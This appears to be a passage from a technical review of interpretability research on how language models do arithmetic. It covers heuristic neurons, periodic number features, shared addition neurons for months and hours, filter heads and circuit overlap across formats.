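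The analysis of errors was less conclusive. Llama-3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones and found that prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons, but that the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. This suggests that the rules cover the failed prompts but sometimes support the right answer too weakly, though the difference and the sample were both small.

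They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The rule neurons appeared gradually. On average, the neurons that kept their rule until the end of training accounted for 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed at a given snapshot. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every snapshot. They found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier method, whereas the small network for modular addition memorised its training pairs before it learned a general method. But the finished Pythia model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so we can learn little from its training about how a model learns to calculate well.

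### How much depends on the choice of rules

The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks because broad rules are easy to match. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that ignores parity would score about 0.5 on that rule, not far below the threshold. On a rule that fits one prompt in ten, such a neuron would score only 0.1, so a score of 0.6 would be strong evidence. Each neuron could also match any of many rules, including 83 possible remainder rules for each number and for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold to balance false matches against missed ones, but they had no correct labels to check against and had to estimate both by hand.

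The researchers acknowledge that the rule types reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise. The labels are also approximate. A neuron that fires when the second number is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200", because the researchers tested only some of the possible ranges. A different set of types could group the same neurons differently, and might show that neurons with unrelated labels belong together.

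### What an algorithm would look like, neuron by neuron

The neuron results contradict the idea that the model uses an algorithm like column subtraction, which has the same steps whatever the answer is. If a model had one component for each step, removing a component should hurt performance on prompts that need that step, such as those that involve borrowing, but not particularly on prompts with answers between 150 and 180.

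These results are also consistent with an algorithm whose steps are spread over many neurons. The procedure Zhou and colleagues describe needs some neurons that favour numbers of about the right size and others that favour numbers with the right remainder. A researcher who examined these neurons one by one would label them as range and remainder rules, and removing them would impair performance selectively. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism, since many rules are of other kinds. That may be right, but the ablations don't show whether the neurons are organised into an algorithm. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its evidence, and notes that one model may use both heuristics and exact computation.

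Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found neurons in Llama-3-8B whose activity depended on the digits in one column, such as the 7 and 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They then ran the model on that sum but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 261 + 512. The sums are 578 and 773, so if the units neurons control only the last digit, the model should answer 573.

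| Model (addition) | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

The table shows how often the answer changed exactly as predicted. These results are strong evidence that the models process the digits at least partly separately, because a random disturbance would rarely change one chosen digit to one chosen value. The separation is especially surprising in Llama-3, where "347" is a single token. But it is far from perfect, and the groups of neurons are large. In Llama-3-8B, the groups together included about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers studied, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

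Baeumel and colleagues suspect that some of the heuristics are fragments of this digit-by-digit process. A neuron that fires on even answers was in the units group, and one that fires on answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that track the last digit or the tens digit of a sum. Some rules fit less neatly because they depend on more than one digit. "Between 150 and 180" depends on the hundreds and the tens, and a remainder after division by 7 depends on every digit.

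### The missing carry

Adding each column separately isn't enough, because 7 + 5 in the units adds one to the tens. Baeumel and colleagues excluded carries from their main experiments and tested them separately. They replaced the activity of the units neurons in 347 + 231 with their activity in 347 + 415. The answer mostly moved towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. They conclude that something outside the units neurons probably handles carries. The tens neurons could do this, because attention has already brought both whole numbers to the position where they act. They could work out the carry from the original units digits, which the swap left in place.

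All these accounts leave a serious gap in explaining how models carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that, because addition requires carrying, the known circuits may not be the only ones involved, or even the main ones. It cites a study that detected carry information with probes but did not show that the model used it.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to represent a carry explicitly when trained on multiplication in a suitable format. The paper suggests that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training text never required them to learn one.

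How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter too. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number like 158 as one token, so all its digits are read and written at once. They warn that a model with one token per digit might work differently. Gemma 2 9B is such a model, and it writes the hundreds digit first. At that step, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that soon shrank, and none for the units. They think the tens neurons may detect a carry. If the model uses only the hundreds and tens at that step, it should get the first digit of 345 + 257 wrong, because the carry into the hundreds starts in the units. Their main prompts couldn't test this because they had no carries.

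### New formats and longer numbers

A rule can cover a narrow range of numbers but still work in many kinds of prompt. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as equations, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Removing these shared neurons badly damaged performance in each format, while removing random neurons had little effect. Feucht and colleagues found that some addition neurons are also used in questions about months and hours. The rules therefore resemble the hypothetical component that adds only even numbers but works with them in any notation.

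Naganna and colleagues also took problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They infer that the model has the right circuit in both formats but fails to activate it properly in one. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because these neurons help write the answer, and the copied activity may supply an answer the model had already computed in the successful run. The neurons also don't behave identically across formats, since only 30.6% of them matched exactly the same types of rule in all three.

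Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested longer numbers in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. The model got 94.4% of new sums in that range right, but only 0.1% when the numbers had one or two more digits. Someone who knew column addition would make more mistakes on longer sums but wouldn't suddenly fail on almost all of them.

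In the same model, linear probes at the end of the prompt read the last digit of the first number with 87% accuracy and the last digit of the second with 98%. They read the last digit of the sum with only 12.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. If the model were computing exact remainders, that digit should be easy to read, so the result fits better with an answer that emerges only when many rules combine.

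The model may still work out the last digit even though the probe failed. A sum below 1,000 is a single token, so the model has to settle every digit at that position to answer correctly. Naganna and colleagues used a different kind of probe on a Llama-3.2-1B without such fine-tuning, and could read the complete answer there with 73% accuracy on problems the model solved. Accuracy first passed 50% in layer 14 of 16, so a probe's success can depend heavily on the layer chosen.

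Barman and colleagues gave the model extra training that encouraged it to represent numerical structure, which raised the probe's accuracy on the sum's last digit to 84.8%. The model then got 26.7% right on numbers one or two digits longer than in training, but still only 0.1% on numbers three or four digits longer. So making the last digit readable to the probe was not enough to give the model a general method. Barman and colleagues caution that longer sums also require the model to represent longer numbers, and that their probes can't fully separate this difficulty from a failure to apply the rule.

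## One addition mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Llama-3.1-8B can answer "What month is six months after August?" correctly with "February". In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues showed that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, rather than moving six places round a circle of twelve months. It does this addition with many of the neurons it uses for "6 + 8 =", and turns 14 into February a few layers later. The model treats weekdays and hours in much the same way.

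### The circle of months doesn't do the adding

Earlier work gave good reason to expect a rotation. The small network for modular addition works by rotating, and Engels and colleagues found days and months arranged in circles inside larger models. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles. On questions like "Two days from Monday is", they changed the part of the model's activation at "Monday" that encodes the circle to the point for another day, and set the rest to an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

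That experiment shows that the model reads the day named in the question from the circle, but not how it then adds two days, which happens later, at the end of the prompt. Having clear circles also isn't enough to do the task. GPT-2 small has them, but it got only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right.

Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle where the addition happens. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found it throughout the model at the token for the starting month or day. At the end of the prompt, a circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, but their other experiments showed that the answer is already there after layer 18.

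Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday on the weekday circle, as if the circle tracked time continuously. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues cast doubt on that interpretation, using prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between the days.

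These results fit the earlier evidence that positions on the circle are meaningful only near the seven days. A model that adds numbers doesn't need meaningful positions between the days, because it only has to identify the starting day.

### Fourteen as a set of angles

The sum takes the form of Fourier features, like those in the small network. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, the angle is

$$\theta_T(n) = 360^\circ \times \frac{n}{T}$$

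with whole turns removed. With a period of 5, for example, 14 makes two full turns and four fifths of another, which leaves 288°. Llama-3.1-8B uses six periods for addition:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 100.8° | 50.4° |
| 15 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 270° | 108° | 54° |
| 24 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 72° | 172.8° | 86.4° |
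| 114 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 252° | 100.8° | 50.4° |

The angle for period 10 gives the last digit, so it can't separate 14 from 24, but the longer periods can. Period 100 alone could in principle identify any number below 100, but it puts 14 and 15 only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could confuse them. Period 2 puts them on opposite sides of the circle. As in the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the long periods give the approximate size and the short ones give the exact number. The six periods together can't separate 14 from 114, because each divides 100 exactly.

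To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles. At period 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These add to 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn, the angle for 14. At period 100, the angles are 21.6° and 28.8°, which add to 50.4°, also the angle for 14. The model doesn't have to carry from the units to the tens, because each angle is based on the whole number. Feucht and colleagues call this "base-10 addition", which refers to the periods, not to adding in columns.

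Earlier work had found much of this in ordinary sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B as a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

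Here $h_a$ is the activation for the number $a$, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. Experiments in GPT-J patched activations from a source sum into another sum with a different first number. The real activation raised the logit of the source sum's answer by up to 8.3. An activation rebuilt from the nine helix terms raised it by up to 7.2, compared with only 3.1 for a polynomial with as many terms. GPT-J's MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

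Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, the name researchers had given the small network's method. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and their evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix was weaker for Llama than for the other models.

Periodic representations of numbers are very common. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other kinds of network and simple word embeddings. The same waves appeared even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. But a model can contain a wave without being able to use it. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a linear probe could read a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings no better than by guessing. On a scale where guessing scores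 0 and perfect reading scores 100, the probe scored 85 with the transformer's embeddings. Researchers therefore have to intervene in a model to show that it adds with these waves.

### Four tasks that meet in layer 18

To find where the model combines "six" with "August", Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a kind of activation patching that replaces only a small part of an activation. For each task and layer, they trained a few directions so that copying the values along them from one prompt to another would change one chosen quantity. If $h_o$ is the original activation, $h_c$ is the activation from the other prompt, and the columns of $R$ are the trained directions, the patched activation is

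$$h = h_o + R\left(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o\right)$$

For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Out of 4,096 directions, the researchers needed 8 for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. The table shows how often the patches at layer 18 had the predicted effect on new pairs of prompts. The researchers made the first two kinds of patch just before the layer's MLP and the third just after it.

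| Task | Starting item | Number added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Before this MLP, the researchers could change the month without changing the number of months, or the reverse. Immediately after it, their success at changing only the month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now change the answer. They had trained the directions separately for each task, so the method did not force the result to be layer 18 for every task.

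Ordinary addition fits this account less well. The researchers could change one number without affecting the other in only 62% to 64% of cases, and they suggest that the two numbers are already partly combined. Part of the addition may therefore happen before layer 18.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

Two tasks could use the same layer for different calculations, so the researchers tested whether results from one task would work in another. If the model represents sums the same way for months and numbers, patching the result of "6 + 8 =" into any month question should produce "February". At layer 18, patches from addition gave the predicted month, day or hour at least 40% of the time in each task. For months, the patches worked about as often as the unpatched model correctly answers questions with sums of that size.

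The opposite patch, which puts the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, should make the model write 14 (6 + 8). Patches from month questions produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is September. This is the clearest evidence against a rotation by months, because 9 and 21 would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

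The answers that were 100 too high are what we would expect from the table of angles. Patching in 14 sometimes gave 114, which has the same angle as 14 at all six periods. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never represents the hundreds in these tasks because the sums are always small. For an ordinary addition prompt, the model must get the hundreds from something else, perhaps the straight part of the helix, and the patch would not have supplied that.

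The hours task also showed that the model adds first and wraps afterwards. A patch from the middle layers carried over the plain sum, such as 26, while a patch from later layers carried over the wrapped hour, such as 2.

### Steering months with directions learned from sums

If the shared code consists of angles, changing the angles should change the month. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The six periods in the table were among those the probes could read reliably. The researchers then used the probe directions to rewrite the sum in the other tasks. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so replacing its angles with those of 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, the probability moved to the intended answer in every task, although the probes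 were trained only on addition.

This is strong evidence that the directions mean the same thing in each task, but weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on them. The researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which they take as a sign that the features alone may not override what later layers compute. Results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The month targets only went from 1 to 12, so this experiment didn't test whether a steered sum of 14 becomes February.

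The two unusual numberings of the weekdays, with Monday as 5 in the patching experiments and Saturday as 0 in steering, may be the same. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10. The weekday steering used only periods 2, 5 and 10, and numbers that differ by 10 have identical angles at all three. Steering towards 0 to 6 would then be equivalent to steering towards 10 to 16, which run from Saturday to Friday.

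In Llama-3.1-8B, directions learned from numbers steer the model's output on days once the days are numbered correctly. This makes it more plausible that swapping last-digit features failed to steer successor heads on days because the days were numbered incorrectly, though that study used different models and tested a different component.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then searched the layer 18 MLP for neurons that write mainly along the directions for the sum. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. With the same cutoff, they found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28 addition neurons. They chose the cutoff by eye, so the exact counts mean little, but the overlap is large.

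To test whether these 28 neurons matter, the researchers set their outputs to zero, or did the same to all the other neurons in that MLP. The cyclic questions in this table add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in this MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

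The last column makes this more convincing than most ablations, because removing the other 99.8% of the layer's neurons did much less damage than removing these 28. Most of the extra addition errors from removing the other neurons were in sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods. The rest of the model remained intact throughout, and it still got 24% of sums right without the 28 neurons, so they are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

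Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on prompts like "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?" and from 19% to 13% on a question about when a pregnant woman will give birth. The intact model struggled with some of these wordings, so those results are weaker evidence about whether the mechanism carries over.

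Each of the 28 neurons belongs to a group with one of the six periods. In Llama, a neuron takes two readings from the residual stream and multiplies them. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 mostly use one reading for the starting hour and the other for the number of hours to add. This suits adding angles, because the trigonometric identity behind the small network's method requires products of one number's wave with the other's. Feucht and colleagues show that for "four hours after 18:00", the vectors produced by the neurons in each of the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 sum to roughly the angle for 22. They don't show that the neurons follow the identity term by term.

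### A narrow rule or part of a wave

Suppose a neuron fires on sums that end in 4. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a last-digit rule, one of the model's many heuristics, while for Feucht and colleagues it could be one part of a code with period 10. The neuron's firing pattern may not show which description is right, because any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is mathematically a sum of waves. A wave can therefore appear in the data even if the model only has a rule about one digit.

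Some of the 28 neurons are as narrow as any heuristic. In one of the period-5 neurons, one reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The neuron should therefore respond to six hours after 15:00 but not to four hours after 17:00, although both come to 21:00. The six neurons with this period cover every combination only when taken together.

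Several observations could distinguish a set of separate rules from a periodic code.

A neuron that detects only sums ending in 4 should respond equally to sums ending in 3 and 9. If its response instead followed a pure wave of period 10, it should respond nearly as strongly to 3 as to 4, and its response to 9 should be the opposite of its response to 4. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the inputs of GPT-J's most important addition neurons. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted values preserved about 75% of performance.

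Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, but they looked at neurons after the activation function, which blocks weak signals. This function keeps a wave's peaks and removes most of its troughs, so a neuron with a wave-like signal can appear to follow a rule. The two studies may well have described the same neurons correctly, one before the activation function and the other after it.

**How outputs combine.** In Llama's layer 18, neurons with the same period write into the same plane, and the planes for different periods are at right angles to one another. The outputs of each group add up to an angle that no single neuron has to specify. This is the best evidence for a periodic code, because separate rules could each raise the logits of matching answers without any such coordination. Month questions also support it, since raising the logits of "4" and "14" doesn't help produce "February"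 unless later layers treat the result as a number.

Removing the neurons for one period should cause errors that the period predicts. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The selective damage in the earlier heuristic study fits both accounts, because removing part of a wave also does the most harm near its peak.

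A cleaner experiment would turn the angle in every group by one step without enlarging the circles. If the model uses a periodic code, each answer should then go up by one, which a collection of unrelated rules would give no reason to expect. The steering experiments were similar, but they used circles ten times the natural size.

Even a clear periodic code wouldn't fully identify the algorithm. Some small networks do modular addition with a variant of the clock called the pizza algorithm, whose scores also depend on the difference between the two numbers. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the waves used by each algorithm explained 81% of the variation in artificial scores for the other, so a researcher who tried only one formula could easily accept the wrong one.

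The addition neurons in layer 18 are better described as parts of a periodic algorithm, because that description predicts how they work together and what happens when someone changes the angles. This description may not fit all the arithmetic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix captured less of what models use for multiplication and division than a general-purpose summary of the same size. A model could easily use a periodic method to add and rely more on narrow rules to multiply.

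### From 14 to February

The model is much better at adding than at turning the sum back into a month. This table shows its accuracy by how many times the sum passes the end of the cycle, with Monday and January counted as 1.

| Task | Not at all | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

If the model added months by rotating around a circle, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". Most errors seem to occur after the addition. When the model gave the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October", patching its intermediate result into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

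Feucht and colleagues did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. The model probably doesn't have a general procedure for taking remainders, since it does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24. It might instead have memorised each pairing separately, such as 13 with January and 14 with February. But its wrong answers are often off by the same number of places, and gaps in a memorised list would probably produce less regular errors.

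The study covers only one model, and the researchers warn against assuming that others work the same way. Other models do have suitable number representations. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the number embeddings of models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This does not show whether those models use the remainders for months.

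All the cyclic questions also asked the model to count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't test subtraction ("What month is four months before July?") or the distance between two months ("How many months is it from July to September?"), so their results don't show whether the 28 neurons would help with either.

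## What separates the mechanisms that carried over from those that did not

No mechanism in the table below has passed all six tests of generality. "Mixed" means a mechanism passed some tests of that kind and failed others, or performed its task on the new inputs but apparently in a different way. The arithmetic rules describe single neurons, such as one that promotes answers between 150 and 180.

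| Mechanism | New tokens | New domains | New formats | Ordinary text | Longer inputs | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor heads | Passed | Mixed | Passed | Passed | Untested | Passed |
| Induction heads | Passed | Passed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Passed |
| Copy suppression (L10H7) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Untested | Mixed |
| Name circuit | Passed | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Mixed |
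| Verb agreement circuit | Passed | Untested | Mixed | Passed | Untested | Mixed |
| Narrow arithmetic rules | Failed | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Failed | Passed |
| Shared addition neurons | Passed | Passed | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Some of the passing marks are generous. Successor heads are marked as carrying over to other models, even though GPT-2 Large has none. The verb circuit is marked as carrying over to ordinary text, but only on Wikipedia sentences that resemble its template. The failing mark for arithmetic on longer numbers is based on a whole model's accuracy, since nobody has measured the individual rules on such sums.

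New tokens seem to be the easiest test. Only the narrow rules fail it, by definition, because a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 does nothing when the answer is 400. Yet Nikankin and colleagues found such rules in all four models they studied, so a mechanism can recur across models and still handle only a narrow range of inputs.

Five explanations could account for the differences between the rows, but each has at least one counterexample. No study has compared all these mechanisms, and seven cases are too few to establish whether any of the explanations is right.

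### One input or two

A successor head needs one input, such as "7", while addition needs two. For the numbers from 1 to 100, a model has 100 successors to learn but 10,000 sums. That might be why successor heads work across many sequences, while the mechanism researchers found for addition is a collection of narrow rules. This explanation is an inference from comparing the two cases, and neither group of researchers proposes it.

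The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are a counterexample, because they combine two inputs and work for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues show that one neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". It also responds to "seventeen hours after 16:00", as we would expect if only the last digits matter.

The number of inputs may matter less than whether the model has a good way to combine them. Llama's MLP neurons combine inputs by multiplying two values they read, and attention heads multiply a query by a key. Induction heads use that product only to match tokens, but some other heads use it to make much more complex comparisons.

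### Filter heads: applying a rule to a list

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how models answer prompts such as "Options: Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen. Find the fruit in the options presented above." In Llama-3.3-70B, they found 79 attention heads, fewer than 2% of the total, whose queries at the end of the prompt hold the selection rule ("is this a fruit?"). The keys hold what the model knows about each item. Leaving out the adjustment for position, a head's attention score for item $j$ is

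$$s_j = \frac{q_{\text{rule}} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The item that fits the rule gets the highest score, and so most of the attention.

To test whether the heads' queries carry the rule, researchers copied them from a prompt about fruit into a prompt that asks for a vehicle from a different list. If the queries do carry the rule, the model should pick the fruit in the new list. It ranked the fruit above the other items in 86% of cases. The success rate was still 80% when the first list contained no fruit, so the queries don't just carry the earlier answer.

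Rules can even be added together. When the researchers summed the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle", the model picked the one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. This can work because, under the formula, the score for the summed query is the sum of the two separate scores, so an item that fits either rule gets a higher score.

The researchers had found the heads using object categories only, then tried other kinds of rule:

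| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Object category ("find the fruit") | 86% |
| Profession ("who is an actor?") | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Nationality of a person | 50% |
| Rhyme ("which word rhymes with glue?") | 4% |

The middle results improved when the prompt first told the model to recall the relevant facts. Adding "Recall the nationality of these people" before the list, for example, raised the rate for nationality to about 63%. So some of the failures probably occurred because the facts weren't yet in the items' vectors when the heads ran. The model must choose rhyming words by some other mechanism, though, because the tests included only prompts that it answered correctly.

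Rules carried over well between languages. In Gemma-2-27B, the success rate was between 76% and 85% for every combination of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Putting the items in a bulleted list instead of on one line made almost no difference. In Llama, the heads also worked on longer lists, with a success rate of about 80% when the list had seven wrong items.

The order of the prompt mattered far more. When the question came before the list in both prompts, the success rate in Gemma was only 5.5%. Llama's rate also dropped to near zero, although Llama itself chose the right item more than 99% of the time in either order. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that when the question comes first, a model can mark each item as a match or not while processing the list, then just look up the mark at the end.

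They tested this in Llama by replacing each item's vectors with vectors for the same word from a text without a question, which should erase any such marks. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. The heads still play some role when the question comes first, since queries taken from those prompts worked 40% of the time in prompts with the question at the end.

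The heads also don't help with every task that involves a list. Sen Sharma and colleagues located the heads for six tasks separately, then stopped them from reading the list at the end of the prompt. On prompts that Llama had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 23% for picking the item that fits, 13% for picking the first one that fits and 9% for the last. But accuracy was still 90% for counting the items that fit and 99% for detecting whether any did. Blocking random heads had little effect on any task.

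Similar heads exist in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with success rates of 83% and 86% for object categories. Filter heads take two inputs, one of which can be almost any category, and they work across languages and in four models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one-input functions become general.

### A shared internal code

A mechanism might carry over because different inputs have similar representations by the time they reach it. The addition neurons are the clearest case, since the model converts months, days and hours to numbers before adding them. Filter heads are another example if "peach" and its French translation have similar vectors by the middle layers.

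Gould and colleagues made this claim for successor heads, and some of their informal tests suggest that the code for position extends beyond sequences. They took the matrix that extracts a token's position in a sequence and applied it to words that aren't part of one. The result for "triangle" decoded to 3, and for "week" to 7. Song and colleagues conjecture more broadly that heads work together through shared subspaces. The idea that a shared code explains which of the seven mechanisms carried over is an inference.

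Successor heads are also the main problem for this explanation. They increment days and letters, but swapping the last-digit features doesn't steer their output for either. So a head can cover many domains without using the same code for all of them, or at least without using the one researchers found. A suitable code isn't enough either, since GPT-2 small places months on a circle but rarely identifies which month comes a few months after another.

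### The same sums in digits and in words

De Varda and colleagues tested directly whether shared components are associated with success on new formats. They gave the same 2,000 problems in four formats to 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers, and the formats ranged from "44 + 22 =" to the Italian "quarantaquattro più ventidue fa".

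For each format, they estimated how much each MLP unit contributed to the model's choice of answer. The method, attribution patching, is a fast approximation of activation patching. It compares a prompt with a version in which every plus is a minus and every minus a plus:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation on the original prompt, $a_i'$ is its activation on the altered prompt, and $M$ measures how strongly the model favors the answer it gave to the original prompt over the answer it gave to the altered one. The method doesn't use the correct answer, so it still works in formats where the model is mostly wrong. The circuit for each format consists of the 1% of units with the highest average attribution.

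| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Correlation across models | Correlation across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

The overlap is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.145 means that roughly a quarter of the units in the English circuit are also in the digit circuit, compared with the 1% we would expect by chance. The three languages ranked in the same order by overlap as by accuracy.

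The correlation across models measures whether models with more overlap are also more accurate in that language. It is the weakest evidence because it covers only 13 models, and a more capable model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons.

The last column avoids that difficulty by comparing problems within one model. It shows how well the model's use of the digit circuit on a problem predicts whether it gets that problem right. The figures are medians for the models with a significant correlation, 12 of the 13 in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The researchers also actually replaced the units' activations instead of estimating the effect of doing so, and the relationship was positive in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format they could test.

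Low use of the digit circuit almost guaranteed a wrong answer, while heavy use only made a right one more likely. We would expect this if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. A model might have the right units for adding and still misread "quarantaquattro" or fail to write the answer.

A simpler measure, answer entropy, often predicts correctness better than the circuit measure does. Answer entropy is how widely the model spreads its probabilities just before it starts to answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, 20.4% in Spanish and 11.1% in Italian, compared with 11.0%, 5.3% and 6.0% for the circuit measure. The circuit measure still added information that entropy lacked, and it did at least as well as two probes trained on 2,000 problems to predict correctness. But someone who only wants to know when to distrust an answer should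 probably start with entropy.

The circuit from any format, not just digits, predicted success in every other format when problems were chosen so that Llama-3.1-8B was equally accurate in each. A circuit from digit problems the model got wrong predicted success on problems written in words poorly or not at all. These results are consistent with a shared set of arithmetic units that each format uses to a different degree, but they don't show that the units run a single algorithm.

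### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks a similar question about variants of one task in one format. Instead of choosing which connections belong to a circuit, Sun gives each connection $e$ a score for how much ablating it changes performance on a group of problems. Two groups have similar circuits if their scores rank the connections in a similar order, and the similarity $K$ is the correlation between the two rankings. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

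$$\inf_{S \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\left[K(c_s, c_{s'})\right] > \varepsilon$$

Each $S$ is one way of dividing the task into groups, $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of such divisions, and $c_s$ is the list of scores for group $s$. The condition is that two groups drawn at random have similar circuits on average, even under the division where the circuits are least similar.

Sun divided addition problems in Gemma-2-2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the groups formed about five families, such as sums of two equally long numbers and sums whose first number is longer. Gemma had different circuits for adding a short number to a long one and for the reverse, and its accuracy on the two sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. A model with one method for addition should treat both alike,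 because order doesn't change a sum. Within a family, accuracy declined more smoothly as the numbers got longer.

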